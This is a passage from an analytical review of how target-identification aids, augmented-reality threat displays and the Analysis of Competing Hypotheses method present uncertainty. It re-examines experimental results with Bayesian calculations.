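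Task difficulty might explain some of the remaining disagreement. In a map-reading experiment by Leitner and Buttenfield, which Chung and Wark also describe, showing uncertainty improved an easy decision about where to put a conservation area but not a harder one about an airport. If that holds for identification, showing uncertainty may help least with the contacts that are hardest to identify. But Endsley and Kiris found no improvement in either their easy driving task or their harder attack task, so difficulty does not reliably predict the benefit either.

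If people and tasks differ this much, one solution is to let users choose the format. Players in the missile game performed best when they could switch between displays. Chung and Wark give reasons for caution, including a study by Omodei and colleagues in which people with more detailed information made worse decisions but thought they had done better. Switching also takes effort. In a flight simulation that Endsley and Kiris describe, pilots who had to request an adviser's recommendation performed worse on the mission, while those who received it automatically did better than pilots with no advice. If a second possibility could change a decision to fire, the screen should therefore show it from the start and provide further detail on request.

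## Target-identification aids for soldiers

Unlike a radar operator, an infantry soldier can usually see the target directly. An identification aid adds to that view and may contradict it. The simplest aids check whether the target carries friendly equipment. The newest use aided target recognition, software that finds and labels possible targets in sensor images for a person to judge. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) reports that US Army researchers are working to bring this software to the small drones that squads fly.

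### Why "unknown" does not mean "enemy"

A rifle-mounted identification aid sends a coded signal to whoever the rifle is pointing at. A friendly soldier's transponder replies, and a light on the rifle shows "friend". If there is no reply, the aid can report only "unknown", because the target could be an enemy, a civilian, a friend whose transponder has a flat battery, or an ally who was never given a transponder.

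The meaning of "unknown" therefore depends on who is in the area and on how many friends lack a working transponder. If f is the share of friends who do not reply, and nobody else ever replies, Bayes' rule gives:

P(friend | no reply) = P(friend) × f ÷ [P(friend) × f + P(not a friend)]

The table shows the chance that an "unknown" person is a friend, using invented figures.

| Share of friends who do not reply | If half the people nearby are friends | If 90% of the people nearby are friends |
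|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 15% |
| 25% | 20% | 69% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |

The same light can therefore be strong evidence that someone is not a friend in one place and almost worthless in another. The presence of civilians further weakens the case for shooting. If 50% of the people nearby are friends, 40% are civilians and 10% are enemies, and a quarter of the friends do not reply, an "unknown" person has a 64% chance of being a civilian, a 20% chance of being a friend and a 16% chance of being an enemy.

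Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, tested a rifle aid whose light came on for a friend and stayed off for "not-a-friend". A missing reply proves that a target is not a friend only if every friend has a working transponder. In their simulation for Canada's defence research agency, 24 people played an infantry soldier who had to shoot only enemies. Each did the task with the rifle aid, with a hand-held map of friendly positions, and with no aid.

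People hit more enemies and shot fewer friends with either aid than with none. Neither aid was more effective than the other overall, but people leaned towards shooting when they had the map and towards holding fire when they had the rifle aid or no aid.

In a second experiment, Bryant and Smith delayed the map's positions by ten seconds. People shot significantly more friendly soldiers, whether or not they knew about the delay, and became strongly inclined to shoot. They still hit about as many enemies. A friendly soldier walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 metres in ten seconds, so he could be standing where the map showed nobody. Like a missing reply, an empty spot on the map could mean either an enemy or a friendly soldier whom the equipment had failed to show.

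### Telling soldiers how reliable "unknown" is

A display can state how often "unknown" turns out to mean "enemy". *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) tested whether this information helps. In the study, 24 participants did a simulated identification task without an aid and with aids whose "unknown" answer was correct 67% or 80% of the time. If friends and enemies were equally common, half or a quarter of the friends, respectively, would have failed to reply. The researchers told only half of the participants how reliable the aid was.

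They measured reliance through response bias, which is a person's willingness to shoot, as distinct from the ability to tell friends from enemies. A soldier who takes "unknown" as evidence of an enemy should need less visual evidence before firing. Suppose the soldier can judge how many times more likely the target's appearance is from an enemy than from a friend. Using the earlier costs of a wrongful shot and of missing an attacker, the soldier should fire when that ratio exceeds:

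[P(friend) ÷ P(enemy)] × [C_wrong ÷ C_miss]

The two probabilities apply after the aid has answered but before the soldier considers the target's appearance. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold in an evenly mixed area is 1 without an aid. It falls to 0.5 after an "unknown" that is right 67% of the time, and to 0.25 after one that is right 80% of the time. Appropriate reliance means that a soldier's willingness to shoot changes by about the right amount as the aid's reliability changes. It would change too little in a soldier who ignored the aid, and too much in one who shot every "unknown" target.

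Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their bias more appropriately than those who did not. Participants who trusted the aid's answers more relied on them more, but beliefs about the aid's reliability did not correlate with reliance. Knowing how reliable an aid is may therefore not be enough to make people rely on it appropriately.

How much a soldier should adjust also depends on how bad each error is. If shooting a friend is ten times as bad as failing to shoot an attacker, the threshold for shooting after an 80% reliable "unknown" is 2.5, meaning the target's appearance must be at least 2.5 times as likely for an enemy as for a friend. A soldier who had learned to treat the two errors as equally bad would shoot too readily and kill too many friends.

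In *Beyond Identity*, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) compared four displays of an aid's reliability, which showed it as a pie chart or a random mesh pattern, either combined with the target's identity or separate from it. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when one graphic showed both. They also distinguished friends from enemies better with the mesh than with the pie chart, although in a second experiment with still scenes this advantage appeared only at lower reliability levels.

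Such a display needs a trustworthy reliability figure, which the rifle cannot work out from missing replies alone. Commanders would have to estimate it from equipment checks and from who is in the area, and update it when either changes. Otherwise, a soldier might use a figure estimated for a unit with good transponders while working beside allies who have none.

Later Canadian work suggests that this kind of information can shift people's judgments in a consistent direction, though perhaps not always a good one. In Motherboard's *Can soldiers trust guns that tell them where to shoot*, Hollands describes tests of automatic target detection. People detected targets much better with the aid than without it, whatever its bias. When the researchers told them about the bias, they were more likely to identify targets in line with it. But someone who knows that an aid labels too many people as enemies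 should instead give its "enemy" labels less weight.

It is less clear why disclosing reliability helped in Wang and colleagues' experiment, while disclosing the map's delay did not help in Bryant and Smith's. One plausible reason is that a person told an aid is "right 80% of the time" knows roughly how much weight to give its answer. Someone who knows the map is ten seconds late still has to work out where each friend might have gone, often while choosing whether to shoot.

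### A threat bar above an approaching soldier

A display can show how strongly the evidence favours an enemy over a friend, rather than just the word "unknown". Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested two ways of doing this in virtual reality. They recruited 36 active-duty US soldiers and analysed data from 29, excluding the other seven for discomfort, very poor performance, incomplete data or drowsiness.

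A computer-generated soldier walked towards the participant from 50 or 75 metres away. The participant had to decide from the soldier's camouflage whether he was a friend or an enemy. The camouflage was either clearly one side's pattern or a blend of both, and the most ambiguous blend was 51% one pattern and 49% the other. The participant also had to watch nearby windows for a civilian.

Each participant worked with three displays:

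- **A plain box** outlined the approaching soldier without giving any threat estimate.
- **A filling bar** above the box ran from empty, meaning "100% friendly", to full, meaning "100% enemy".
- **A row of ten dots** above the box showed the same estimate rounded to the nearest 10%, so 75% filled eight dots.

The simulated estimate changed ten times a second, becoming more accurate and less variable as the target approached. The researchers based this design on hypothetical outcome plots, which convey uncertainty by flashing a series of possible values. A viewer who watches for long enough can see how much the values vary, but one who only glances may see a single unrepresentative value.

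Gardony and colleagues expected both threat displays to improve accuracy and the dots to work best, but overall error barely changed. Error depended more on the target's ambiguity and starting distance. Participants misjudged 48% of the most ambiguous targets and 27% of the clearly marked ones, and 40% of the targets that started farther away and 30% of the nearer ones.

Among clearly marked targets shown with the plain box, "enemy" responses were wrong less often than "friendly" responses, which suggests that participants wanted stronger evidence before calling someone an enemy. The researchers call this a conservative bias and attribute it to military training in avoiding friendly fire. For distant targets, the bias disappeared with both threat displays.

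The first two columns of figures below give the study's estimates for distant, clearly marked targets. The last two convert those estimates into the share of each group that participants misidentified, assuming that half of these targets were enemies and treating the estimates as simple proportions.

| Display | "Enemy" responses that were wrong | "Friendly" responses that were wrong | Friends called enemies | Enemies called friends |
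|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain box | 0.18 | 0.38 | 10% | 55% |
| Filling bar | 0.39 | 0.39 | 39% | 39% |
| Ten dots | 0.33 | 0.37 | 29% | 42% |

On these figures, "reduced bias" means that participants called more friends enemies. The errors became more evenly balanced because "enemy" responses became less accurate, while "friendly" responses hardly changed. Participants also recognised more of the real enemies, so the change might be worthwhile if missing an enemy were much worse than shooting a friend. By this conversion, the dots beat the plain box only if missing an enemy is more than about 1.4 times as bad as shooting a friend, and the bar does so only if it is more than about 1.8 times as bad.

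However, the evidence for this change is weak. Gardony and colleagues compared "enemy" with "friendly" responses separately for each display, but they report no direct comparison of the box with the bar or the dots for these targets. A clear bias with one display and no clear bias with another does not establish that the displays differ. The 95% intervals for wrong "enemy" responses, 0.06 to 0.34 with the box and 0.20 to 0.47 with the dots, overlap considerably.

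The printed interval for the bar, 0.01 to 0.22, excludes the estimate of 0.39. The interval is probably wrong rather than the estimate, because the study also reports a difference of 0.00 between wrong "enemy" and wrong "friendly" responses with the bar, which is consistent with estimates of 0.39 for both. The error leaves no usable measure of uncertainty for the bar, the display with the largest apparent effect.

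The number of decisions was probably small too. Gardony and colleagues say they followed the procedure of their earlier experiment, *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, which used 24 trials for each display. If they kept that number, each participant saw only four distant, clearly marked targets with each display, which makes at most 116 decisions per display. By the same conversion, only about 32 of the decisions made with the box would have been "enemy" responses, and about six of those would have been wrong. A few different answers could therefore have changed the result noticeably.

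The researchers conclude that participants trusted the threat displays more when the target was hard to see. This is plausible, but they infer trust from the pattern of errors. Participants may instead have read the estimate too early. They took an average of 3.3 seconds to respond, and the estimate was least accurate when a target was far away, so someone who answered quickly could have relied on a bar that would soon have changed. The researchers could not analyse whether the displays affected speed, because a coding error delayed responses to distant targets by about a second.

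Haste probably also helps explain why participants misjudged so many clear targets. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), responses averaged 15.7 seconds, and soldiers misjudged only 6.6% of clearly marked targets. The later version encouraged quick decisions by adding points and a small chance that the enemy would shoot first. But as in the Tornado case, showing how long it was safe to wait might have helped more than a bar or a row of dots.

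The earlier results also cast doubt on the idea that soldiers usually respond to uncertainty with caution. When the camouflage was blended, soldiers mistook friends for enemies more often than the reverse. They erred toward caution only with clearly marked targets, where they had the least reason to be unsure. The conservative bias may therefore depend more on the task than on a general rule learned in training.

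### Highlights that show degrees of threat

Gabriella Larkin and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory have proposed showing uncertainty in the highlight itself. Their article in the journal of a Pentagon information centre, DSIAC (2020), makes seven recommendations for target-recognition displays in rifle sights and headsets. The first five concern the highlight:

1. It should show threat information on a continuous scale instead of sorting targets into threats and non-threats.
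2. It should be part of the target's appearance instead of a box around the area.
3. It should include the software's certainty.
4. It should probably be yellow, because red can be confused with a rifle sight's aiming mark and green with foliage.
5. It should change gradually, because sudden changes distract people.

In the version they describe, the software gives everyone it detects a soft glow, which brightens as the probability of a threat rises. This could prevent several problems with a two-category display. If a target's score stays close to the cut-off, its highlight may keep switching between red and green. A soldier may also give equal attention to two red targets, although the software rates one as almost certainly a threat and the other as very uncertain. And the soldier may be slow to notice that someone marked as harmless has drawn a weapon.

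The researchers prefer a glow to a percentage beside the target because reading a separate number takes up visual working memory, which can hold only a little information at once. Neyedli and colleagues got better results with combined graphics, which supports this. The DSIAC article suggests that a highlight could encode identity, uncertainty and priority. But if brightness represented all three, a dim glow could mean that someone is probably harmless, that the software has little evidence, or that the person is dangerous but less urgent than someone else. Like a faded radar icon, the glow also could not show what the target might be if not an enemy.

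Soldiers have tested parts of this proposal, with disappointing results. The earlier virtual-reality experiment by Gardony's group compared a yellow box, a soft yellow glow and no highlight, using data from 40 soldiers. Which of the three they used made little difference to how well they found or identified the approaching soldier or noticed civilians in the windows. They also had a worse experience with the glow. But that glow did not vary with the probability of a threat, so the experiment tested only its softness. The later bar and dots did show probability, but they were separate from the target, contrary to the recommendations. Neither experiment shows how well a glow that varied with probability would work.

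The last two recommendations concern testing. Larkin and colleagues want tests in which the threat changes, for example when someone hides a weapon or walks behind a bush. A falling score can then mean either that the person has become less dangerous or that the sensor has lost sight of the weapon. They also want tests to include targets the aid misses and harmless people it marks by mistake. Researchers would learn little about over-trust from an experiment in which every highlight is correct.

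### Targets that the aid does not mark

A highlight draws a soldier's attention and can make anything that isn't highlighted harder to notice. The 2022 experiment's literature review calls this attentional tunnelling. It cites studies in which prominent cues drew people's attention away from unexpected targets, and medical studies in which radiologists using computer-aided detection sometimes stopped searching too soon. The DSIAC article reports that computer-aided detection has, on balance, done little to help find tumours. It recommends soft highlighting partly because Kneusel and Mozer found that soft highlighting interfered less with detecting targets the software had missed.

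But unmarked targets do not always cause problems. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) asked 140 students and online workers to click on every tank in pictures of grassland. An aid marked possible targets with a prominent tank icon. For some participants, its only errors were leaving tanks unmarked, and for the others, its only errors were putting icons over houses. Its reliability ranged from 25% to 100%.

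Even when the aid failed to mark most of the tanks, participants found about as many as they did without it, because they spent longer searching. False marks did much more harm than omissions. Participants who saw false marks were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as those whose aid made omissions, even though the aid had marked every tank they missed. They were also twice as likely to click on something that was not a tank. As false marks became more common, participants spent less time on each picture, and Monfort and colleagues suggest that the clutter led them to give up.

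This conflicts less with the evidence on tunnelling than it seems to. Participants knew that some of the aids were unreliable, and had practised with a very unreliable one. They also knew exactly what an unmarked target would look like and had as long as they wanted to find it. A soldier who is watching a marked person and does not expect a second attacker has less reason and less time to keep searching. Omissions are therefore likely to do more harm in combat than in this experiment, though the experiment cannot show how much more.

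The false marks did more harm at longer distances, presumably because participants could not easily check whether a distant object was a tank. Gardony and colleagues' threat displays also seemed to have more influence on judgements of distant targets. When soldiers cannot see well, an aid is most useful, but its mistakes are also hardest to catch.

Participants reported similar trust in the aid whether it made omissions or false marks, even though their performance differed greatly. Monfort and colleagues warn that soldiers who can adjust an aid's sensitivity may set it too high, because missing an attacker seems worse than checking a few harmless objects. After enough false marks, however, they may start to miss real attackers.

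A highlight that varies in brightness could ease this choice. An ordinary aid must either mark a target that is 20% likely to be a threat or leave it unmarked. A soft highlight could mark it faintly, so that the soldier notices it but doesn't treat it like a target that is 90% likely to be a threat. But this would add marks to the soldier's view, and Monfort and colleagues' results give reason to worry about that. Their icons were highly visible and all looked the same, so faint marks might be less harmful. A useful test would compare the two designs in scenes with many harmless people, and count both the attackers soldiers missed and the harmless people they shot.

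### Probabilities on a shared map

Commanders may see the results of target recognition on a map, along with reports from other units. A map has more room for text than a rifle sight, but it may also show many more targets. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) tested two ways of adding probabilities for target identities to the Tactical Awareness Kit, software that gives military users a common map. One version always showed the probabilities in a label beside each target, while the other showed a dot that users had to hover over to see the probabilities.

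The researchers simulated a military operation and paused it at decision points to measure how well users understood the situation. Users with the permanent labels understood it best. The researchers note that permanent labels ensured that people read all the relevant probabilities, because they did not have to ask for them. Endsley and Kiris described a similar advantage for pilots who received advice automatically.

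The sample was small, and the experiment compared only two designs. Users who can always see a label are also likely to do well on a test of the information on it. Doing well on such a test does not establish that they would choose better targets or weight the probabilities correctly.

The advantage might also shrink on a crowded map, where labels could overlap or hide other information. Designers could keep permanent labels for targets someone is considering attacking and use dots for the rest. Those labels should include any plausible civilian or friendly identity, because a commander looking at a map cannot check the target by eye as a soldier sometimes can.

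## Analysis of Competing Hypotheses: the analyst's matrix and its tests

The aids described so far mostly serve people who must act within seconds or minutes. Intelligence analysts usually have longer, and many learn to compare explanations in a table. Their best-known method is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer of the CIA set out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He wanted to counter confirmation bias by making analysts check each item of evidence against every hypothesis, including those they don't believe.

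### The eight steps

British intelligence trainers have taught a later version of the method, which Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, describe in full. The analyst should:

1. list all the possible hypotheses, which must be mutually exclusive;
2. list the relevant evidence, including assumptions and the absence of anything one would expect to see if a hypothesis were true;
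3. draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then work along each row, rating the item as consistent, inconsistent or not applicable for each hypothesis, with a double rating for compelling items;
4. delete items that do not help to tell the hypotheses apart, and reconsider the list of hypotheses;
5. add up the inconsistent ratings for each hypothesis and tentatively treat the one with the lowest total as the most likely;
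6. check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong or misleading;
7. report how likely all the hypotheses are relative to each other, and why the others were rejected;
8. list future observations that would support or undermine the conclusion.

The fifth step is unusual because evidence that fits a hypothesis does not count in its favour. The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that observations can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. It also has practical appeal, because an analyst can usually find plenty of evidence that fits a favourite explanation, and much of it would fit the rivals too. But Popper was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes, whereas few single reports could refute "this aircraft is an airliner".

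### How the software keeps score

Analysts often fill in the matrix with software from the Palo Alto Research Center. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, based an experiment's scoring table on this software. The analyst first rates the reliability and relevance of each item of evidence as high, medium or low. These ratings set the penalty a hypothesis receives when the item is "very inconsistent" with it.

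| | High relevance | Medium relevance | Low relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reliability | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Medium reliability | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Low reliability | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

An "inconsistent" rating carries half the penalty. "Neutral", "consistent" and "very consistent" all score zero.

In one of Karvetski and Mandel's cases, the analyst must decide whether someone suspected of painting graffiti is a gang member or a street artist. A background check indicates that he is likely a street artist, and an informant of unknown reliability agrees, but a completely reliable informant says he is a gang member. Their sample ratings give "gang member" a penalty of 2.5 and "street artist" a penalty of 4, so "gang member" ranks first. Bayes' rule, with the probabilities they use to illustrate the same case, also puts "gang member" first, at 84%. That probability can't be calculated from the penalty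 scores alone.

### The radar contact in a matrix

The radar contact from the opening section shows how the two methods can give different results. The ratings below are one reasonable interpretation of its likelihoods, and both items have medium reliability and relevance.

| | Airliner | Fighter | Friendly military |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transponder reply | Very inconsistent (2) | Consistent (0) | Inconsistent (1) |
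| Heading towards the ship | Neutral (0) | Consistent (0) | Neutral (0) |
| **Inconsistency score** | **2** | **0** | **1** |
| Bayes' rule, fighter's prior 0.02 | 29% | 58% | 13% |
| Bayes' rule, fighter's prior 0.002 | 61% | 12% | 27% |

The matrix ranks the fighter first whatever its prior, because the method does not use priors. When the fighter's prior is 0.002, the matrix ranks the three explanations in the reverse of the correct order.

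An analyst could add the row "nearly all aircraft here are airliners" and rate it very inconsistent with a fighter and inconsistent with a friendly military aircraft. All three explanations would then score 2. This is an improvement, but the row would get the same ratings whether one aircraft in 50 or one in 500 was a fighter, so the matrix would show a tie in both cases.

The scores also treat strong and weak evidence too much alike. Silence is 45 times as likely from a fighter as from an airliner, yet it counts only 2 points against the airliner. Two items that were each twice as likely from a fighter could also count 2 points against it in total if the analyst rated both "inconsistent", although together they would favour the fighter by only 4 to 1. The heading has no effect on the scores, because "consistent" and "neutral" both count as zero.

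Dhami and colleagues describe a UK Defence Intelligence manual that departs from Heuer's rule. Under the manual, analysts score from 0 to 4 how likely each piece of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, then add up the scores. This is the right question to score, but Bayes' rule multiplies likelihoods. Adding the scores gives the same ranking only if they are logarithms of the likelihoods, and the manual's scores are not logarithms.

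Counting only inconsistencies also favours hypotheses that are vague or predict little. The private light aircraft from the opening section is consistent with the silence and neutral on the heading, so it would score zero and tie with the fighter, although Bayes' rule made the fighter about four times as likely. "Something else" would do even better in many matrices, because hardly any evidence is inconsistent with it.

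ACH gives no guidance on how to handle evidence that is not independent, so an analyst could penalise a hypothesis twice for one observation that two ships report. Karvetski and Mandel cite an experiment in which people using ACH rated two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. This effect was stronger when the overlap was made more obvious. Seeing two rows with the same pattern may have encouraged people to copy the ratings from one to the other.

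### Confirmation bias and the USS Iowa

These flaws would matter less if the method still made analysts more open to evidence against their favoured explanation. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) tested whether it did in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, a study at MITRE, a US research organisation. They gave 24 people 60 items of evidence about the 1989 gun turret explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. The possible causes were a crewman ramming the powder bags in too hard, static electricity from friction, and a device planted by the gun captain.

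The evidence arrived in four rounds of 15 items. After each round, participants divided 100 points among the causes to show how likely they thought each one was. The 12 people using ACH rated each item against each cause as they read it, while the other 12 did this only at the end.

Participants gave more favourable ratings to new evidence for causes they already believed in. The correlation between confidence in a cause and the ratings of the next round's evidence was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants gave less weight to items that supported causes they thought unlikely, but they seldom misread evidence altogether.

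The picture changed when the researchers separated people by experience.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| No experience of intelligence analysis | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| Experience of intelligence analysis | 0.30 | 0.18 |

ACH seems to have greatly reduced the bias among beginners, while the difference among experienced analysts could easily be due to chance. But the study included only seven beginners who used ACH and five who did not, and the statistical test treated nine correlations from the same few people as independent. The researchers also had not planned to compare beginners with experienced analysts. The finding is a reason to run a larger test with trainees, but it is too weak to justify training everyone.

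The experiment also could not show whether ACH led people to the right answer, because nobody has conclusively established what caused the explosion. Cheikes and colleagues mention an earlier test by Folker (1999), in which the method helped intelligence analysts solve one problem but not another.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Dhami and colleagues used a problem with a known answer. Fifty British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (the priors) and 12 facts about the man, such as his age group and languages. They also knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. If the facts are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he is from the Conda tribe, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda.

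Half of the analysts, chosen at random, had half a day of ACH training and then used the method. The others worked however they liked.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all 12 facts | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how diagnostic the facts were | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether the conclusion depended on a few facts or assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the priors | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
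| Reached a conclusion that matched their own workings | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

ACH made analysts more thorough but no more accurate. Neither group did much better than the one in four expected from guessing. Neglecting the priors would have misled even a perfect reasoner, because Bayes' rule with equal priors ranks Acanda, the least likely tribe, first at 36% and Conda second at 33%. But the group that used the priors also did poorly, so many of its analysts must have made other mistakes.

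Only five of the 25 analysts in the ACH group followed the rule of counting inconsistent evidence alone, and 19 counted both consistent and inconsistent evidence, so a defender could argue that the experiment did not test the method as Heuer designed it. But following the rule strictly would not have helped much. If an analyst rated a fact "very inconsistent" with a tribe when only 10% of its members shared that characteristic with the man, and "inconsistent" when 25% did, with no penalty for anything more common, every tribe would score 7. If the analyst also counted 40% as inconsistent, Dengo, the second most likely tribe, would score 9 and come last, and the other three would still tie. In the experiment, 20 of the 25 analysts using ACH ranked at least two tribes equal, compared with three of the 16 others whose rankings the researchers could assess.

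The analysts then filled in a questionnaire, giving a probability for each tribe. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their sum averaged 177% for analysts who used ACH and 154% for those who did not. The ACH group's probabilities were off by an average of 26 percentage points per tribe, and the other group's by 21. Neither difference was statistically clear, so the experiment is better evidence that ACH did not help than that it did harm.

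The questionnaire also asked how useful each fact was. The ACH group's answers matched the facts' real diagnostic value much better, with a correlation of 0.68 compared with 0.17. Rating each fact against all four tribes probably helped them notice which facts distinguished between the tribes. Yet the analysts in this group who judged usefulness best were hardly more accurate about the tribes than the rest, because they could not combine the evidence they had correctly identified as useful. These results support the criticism, made in *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025) in the CIA's own journal, that Heuer and his later co-author Randolph Pherson blame failures on emotion and psychological bias while neglecting errors of logic.

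### Evidence from unreliable sources

The tribe problem gave analysts exact and truthful information, which real intelligence rarely provides. Karvetski and Mandel therefore tested 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, who were not analysts. They were given six graffiti cases like the one described earlier, with verbal probabilities and informants graded for reliability. About half of the participants used ACH.

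Each participant first said what probability they associated with phrases and grades such as "highly likely" or "completely reliable". The researchers put these numbers into Bayes' rule and compared the results with the participant's later judgements. The calculations and judgements favoured the same explanation about 65% of the time, and ACH made no clear difference. Participants in both groups also stayed too close to 50%. Their judgements were on average 13 points away from it, compared with 33 points for the probabilities calculated from their own numbers.

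The six cases formed three pairs. Both cases in a pair had the same evidence, but the two explanations were swapped, so a consistent person would swap their probabilities too. People using ACH were off by 22 points on average and the others by 18, a difference of borderline statistical significance. ACH has more steps than unaided judgement, and each step gives a person another chance to be inconsistent.

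In their matrix ratings, people using ACH also gave too much weight to unreliable claims. If an informant is as likely to be wrong as right, his claim should not favour either explanation, but they gave such claims about 30% of the weight they gave to perfectly reliable ones. Several worthless reports could therefore outweigh a good one. The other group may have made the same mistake, but its members did not fill in a matrix that would have shown it.

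Other tests have been no more encouraging. Karvetski and Mandel report that Whitesmith (2019) found no reduction in confirmation bias or in the influence of evidence order. Maegherman and colleagues (2020) gave 191 law students a case against a suspect. Those trained in ACH judged his guilt much as the others did, and both groups chose more questions that could help clear him than could incriminate him. Mandel is an author of several of the other tests, so a similar result from a separate team makes their findings more convincing.

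### Does the matrix need to look like that?

In Heuer's layout, the analyst reads down a column to judge a hypothesis, although people who read English are used to reading across. Researchers tested the layout by giving 161 staff and students at a British university the same evidence in one of three forms: Heuer's matrix, a matrix with the hypotheses down the side, or paragraphs of text. They designed one problem so that anyone who counted only supporting evidence would choose a different hypothesis from someone who also counted opposing evidence.

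People who saw the hypotheses listed down the side were less likely to choose the answer reached by counting only supporting evidence. Heuer's layout showed no such advantage. Reading across a row may make it easier to weigh all the evidence about one explanation before moving to the next. All three groups responded about equally well to changes in how credible the evidence was. A software designer could easily try this change, but the finding comes from one problem and a sample made up largely of young students.

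The researchers also gave Heuer's layout, without the rest of his method, to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. Two-thirds weighed the evidence on both sides, 19% counted only support and 15% counted only evidence against. Counting only support, a form of confirmation bias, was therefore less common than the case for ACH assumes. Of those who weighed both sides, 98% changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed. Only a third of those who counted just the evidence against, as ACH recommends, did the same, but that group had about nine people, so the figure is very imprecise.

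### Correcting and averaging the probabilities

In the tribe experiment, two simple calculations improved accuracy more than the training did. The analysts' original probabilities were off by an average of 23 points. The researchers first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities by the smallest amount that made them add up to 100%, which cut the error to 15 points. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9. Averaging groups of just three produced most of that second gain.

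The table applies the same idea to the radar contact, with three invented analysts. It uses a simpler correction, dividing each probability by the analyst's total, which worked slightly better than the smallest adjustment in the tribe experiment. The error is the average distance from the 58%, 29% and 13% that Bayes' rule gives.

| | Fighter | Airliner | Friendly military | Total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
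| Analyst A | 80% | 50% | 30% | 160% | 20 points |
| Analyst B | 60% | 60% | 30% | 150% | 17 points |
| Analyst C | 90% | 20% | 10% | 120% | 15 points |
| A, corrected | 50% | 31% | 19% | 100% | 5 points |
| B, corrected | 40% | 40% | 20% | 100% | 12 points |
| C, corrected | 75% | 17% | 8% | 100% | 11 points |
| **Average of the corrected answers** | **55%** | **29%** | **16%** | **100%** | **2 points** |

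The average does well here because B underestimates the fighter and C overestimates it. If all three had used the same outdated prior, they would have agreed on the wrong answer, and averaging could not have fixed it.

The gains in the experiment are also less impressive than they look. An analyst who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have been off by about 13 points, slightly less than the average corrected answer was. Much of the improvement therefore came from removing excess probability rather than from insight into the evidence. Averaging did, however, bring the ranking of the tribes closer to the correct one, which did not happen when the researchers averaged random numbers.

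Training can also help if it teaches analysts how to combine evidence. Karvetski and Mandel cite a 2015 experiment by Mandel in which analysts learned to draw natural sampling trees, which replace probabilities with counts. For the radar contact, an analyst would imagine 1,000 aircraft: 900 airliners, 20 fighters and 80 friendly military aircraft. About 18 of the airliners, 18 of the fighters and 8 of the friendly aircraft would not answer the ship's query, so 18 of the 44 silent aircraft, or 41%, are fighters. The share of analysts who always chose the explanation to which they had given the higher probability rose from 53% before the training to 83% afterwards. Such consistency is a minimal standard, but ACH did not improve it in the graffiti cases.

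### Putting a Bayesian network behind the matrix

Some researchers want to keep the comparison of hypotheses but replace the scoring. Dhami and colleagues list several proposals, including a 2013 version by Karvetski, Olson, Gantz and Cross that uses a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others, with a table of probabilities for each variable. A computer can apply Bayes' rule to the whole diagram, including the prior probabilities.

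A network can represent dependence between pieces of evidence, which a matrix cannot. Suppose the ship queries the silent aircraft again and gets no reply. The second silence may have the same cause as the first, because a broken transponder would stay silent both times and a fault in the ship's own equipment would make every aircraft seem silent. Treating the second silence as independent evidence would raise the probability of a fighter from 58% to 97%. In a network, the analyst can instead add "the ship's equipment is faulty" as a possible cause of both silences.

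That requires another number, which can strongly affect the answer. The table shows the effect after one unanswered query, assuming a fault makes every aircraft seem silent.

| Prior probability of a fault | Fighter | Airliner | Friendly military |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58% | 29% | 13% |
| 1% | 50% | 37% | 12% |
| 10% | 23% | 67% | 10% |

Getting such numbers from people is called elicitation, and it is the main practical obstacle. With four hypotheses and 12 yes-or-no items, as in the tribe problem, an analyst needs 48 likelihoods if the items are independent given the hypothesis. If any item could depend on any combination of the others, the analyst needs 16,380. A network keeps the number manageable by including only the dependencies that matter, but someone has to identify them.

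Karvetski and Mandel's experiment shows that even five numbers can be hard to collect. Nearly a third of the participants gave at least one probability of exactly 0 or 1, which no later evidence could change. For 10% of participants, this meant that Bayes' rule required dividing by zero. The researchers had to replace the zeros with 0.0001 and the ones with 0.9999.

People also disagree about what the intelligence grades mean. When an informant's reliability "cannot be judged" and his claim is "possibly true", Karvetski and Mandel's participants put the chance that he was right at 44% on average, while intelligence experts in an earlier unpublished study put it at 53%. If there are two possible explanations, 44% makes his report slight evidence against his claim, while 53% makes it slight evidence in favour. A good interface could warn analysts about zeros and show how much the result depends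 on each number, but it could not determine what a vague grade means.

### Transparency and the American standards

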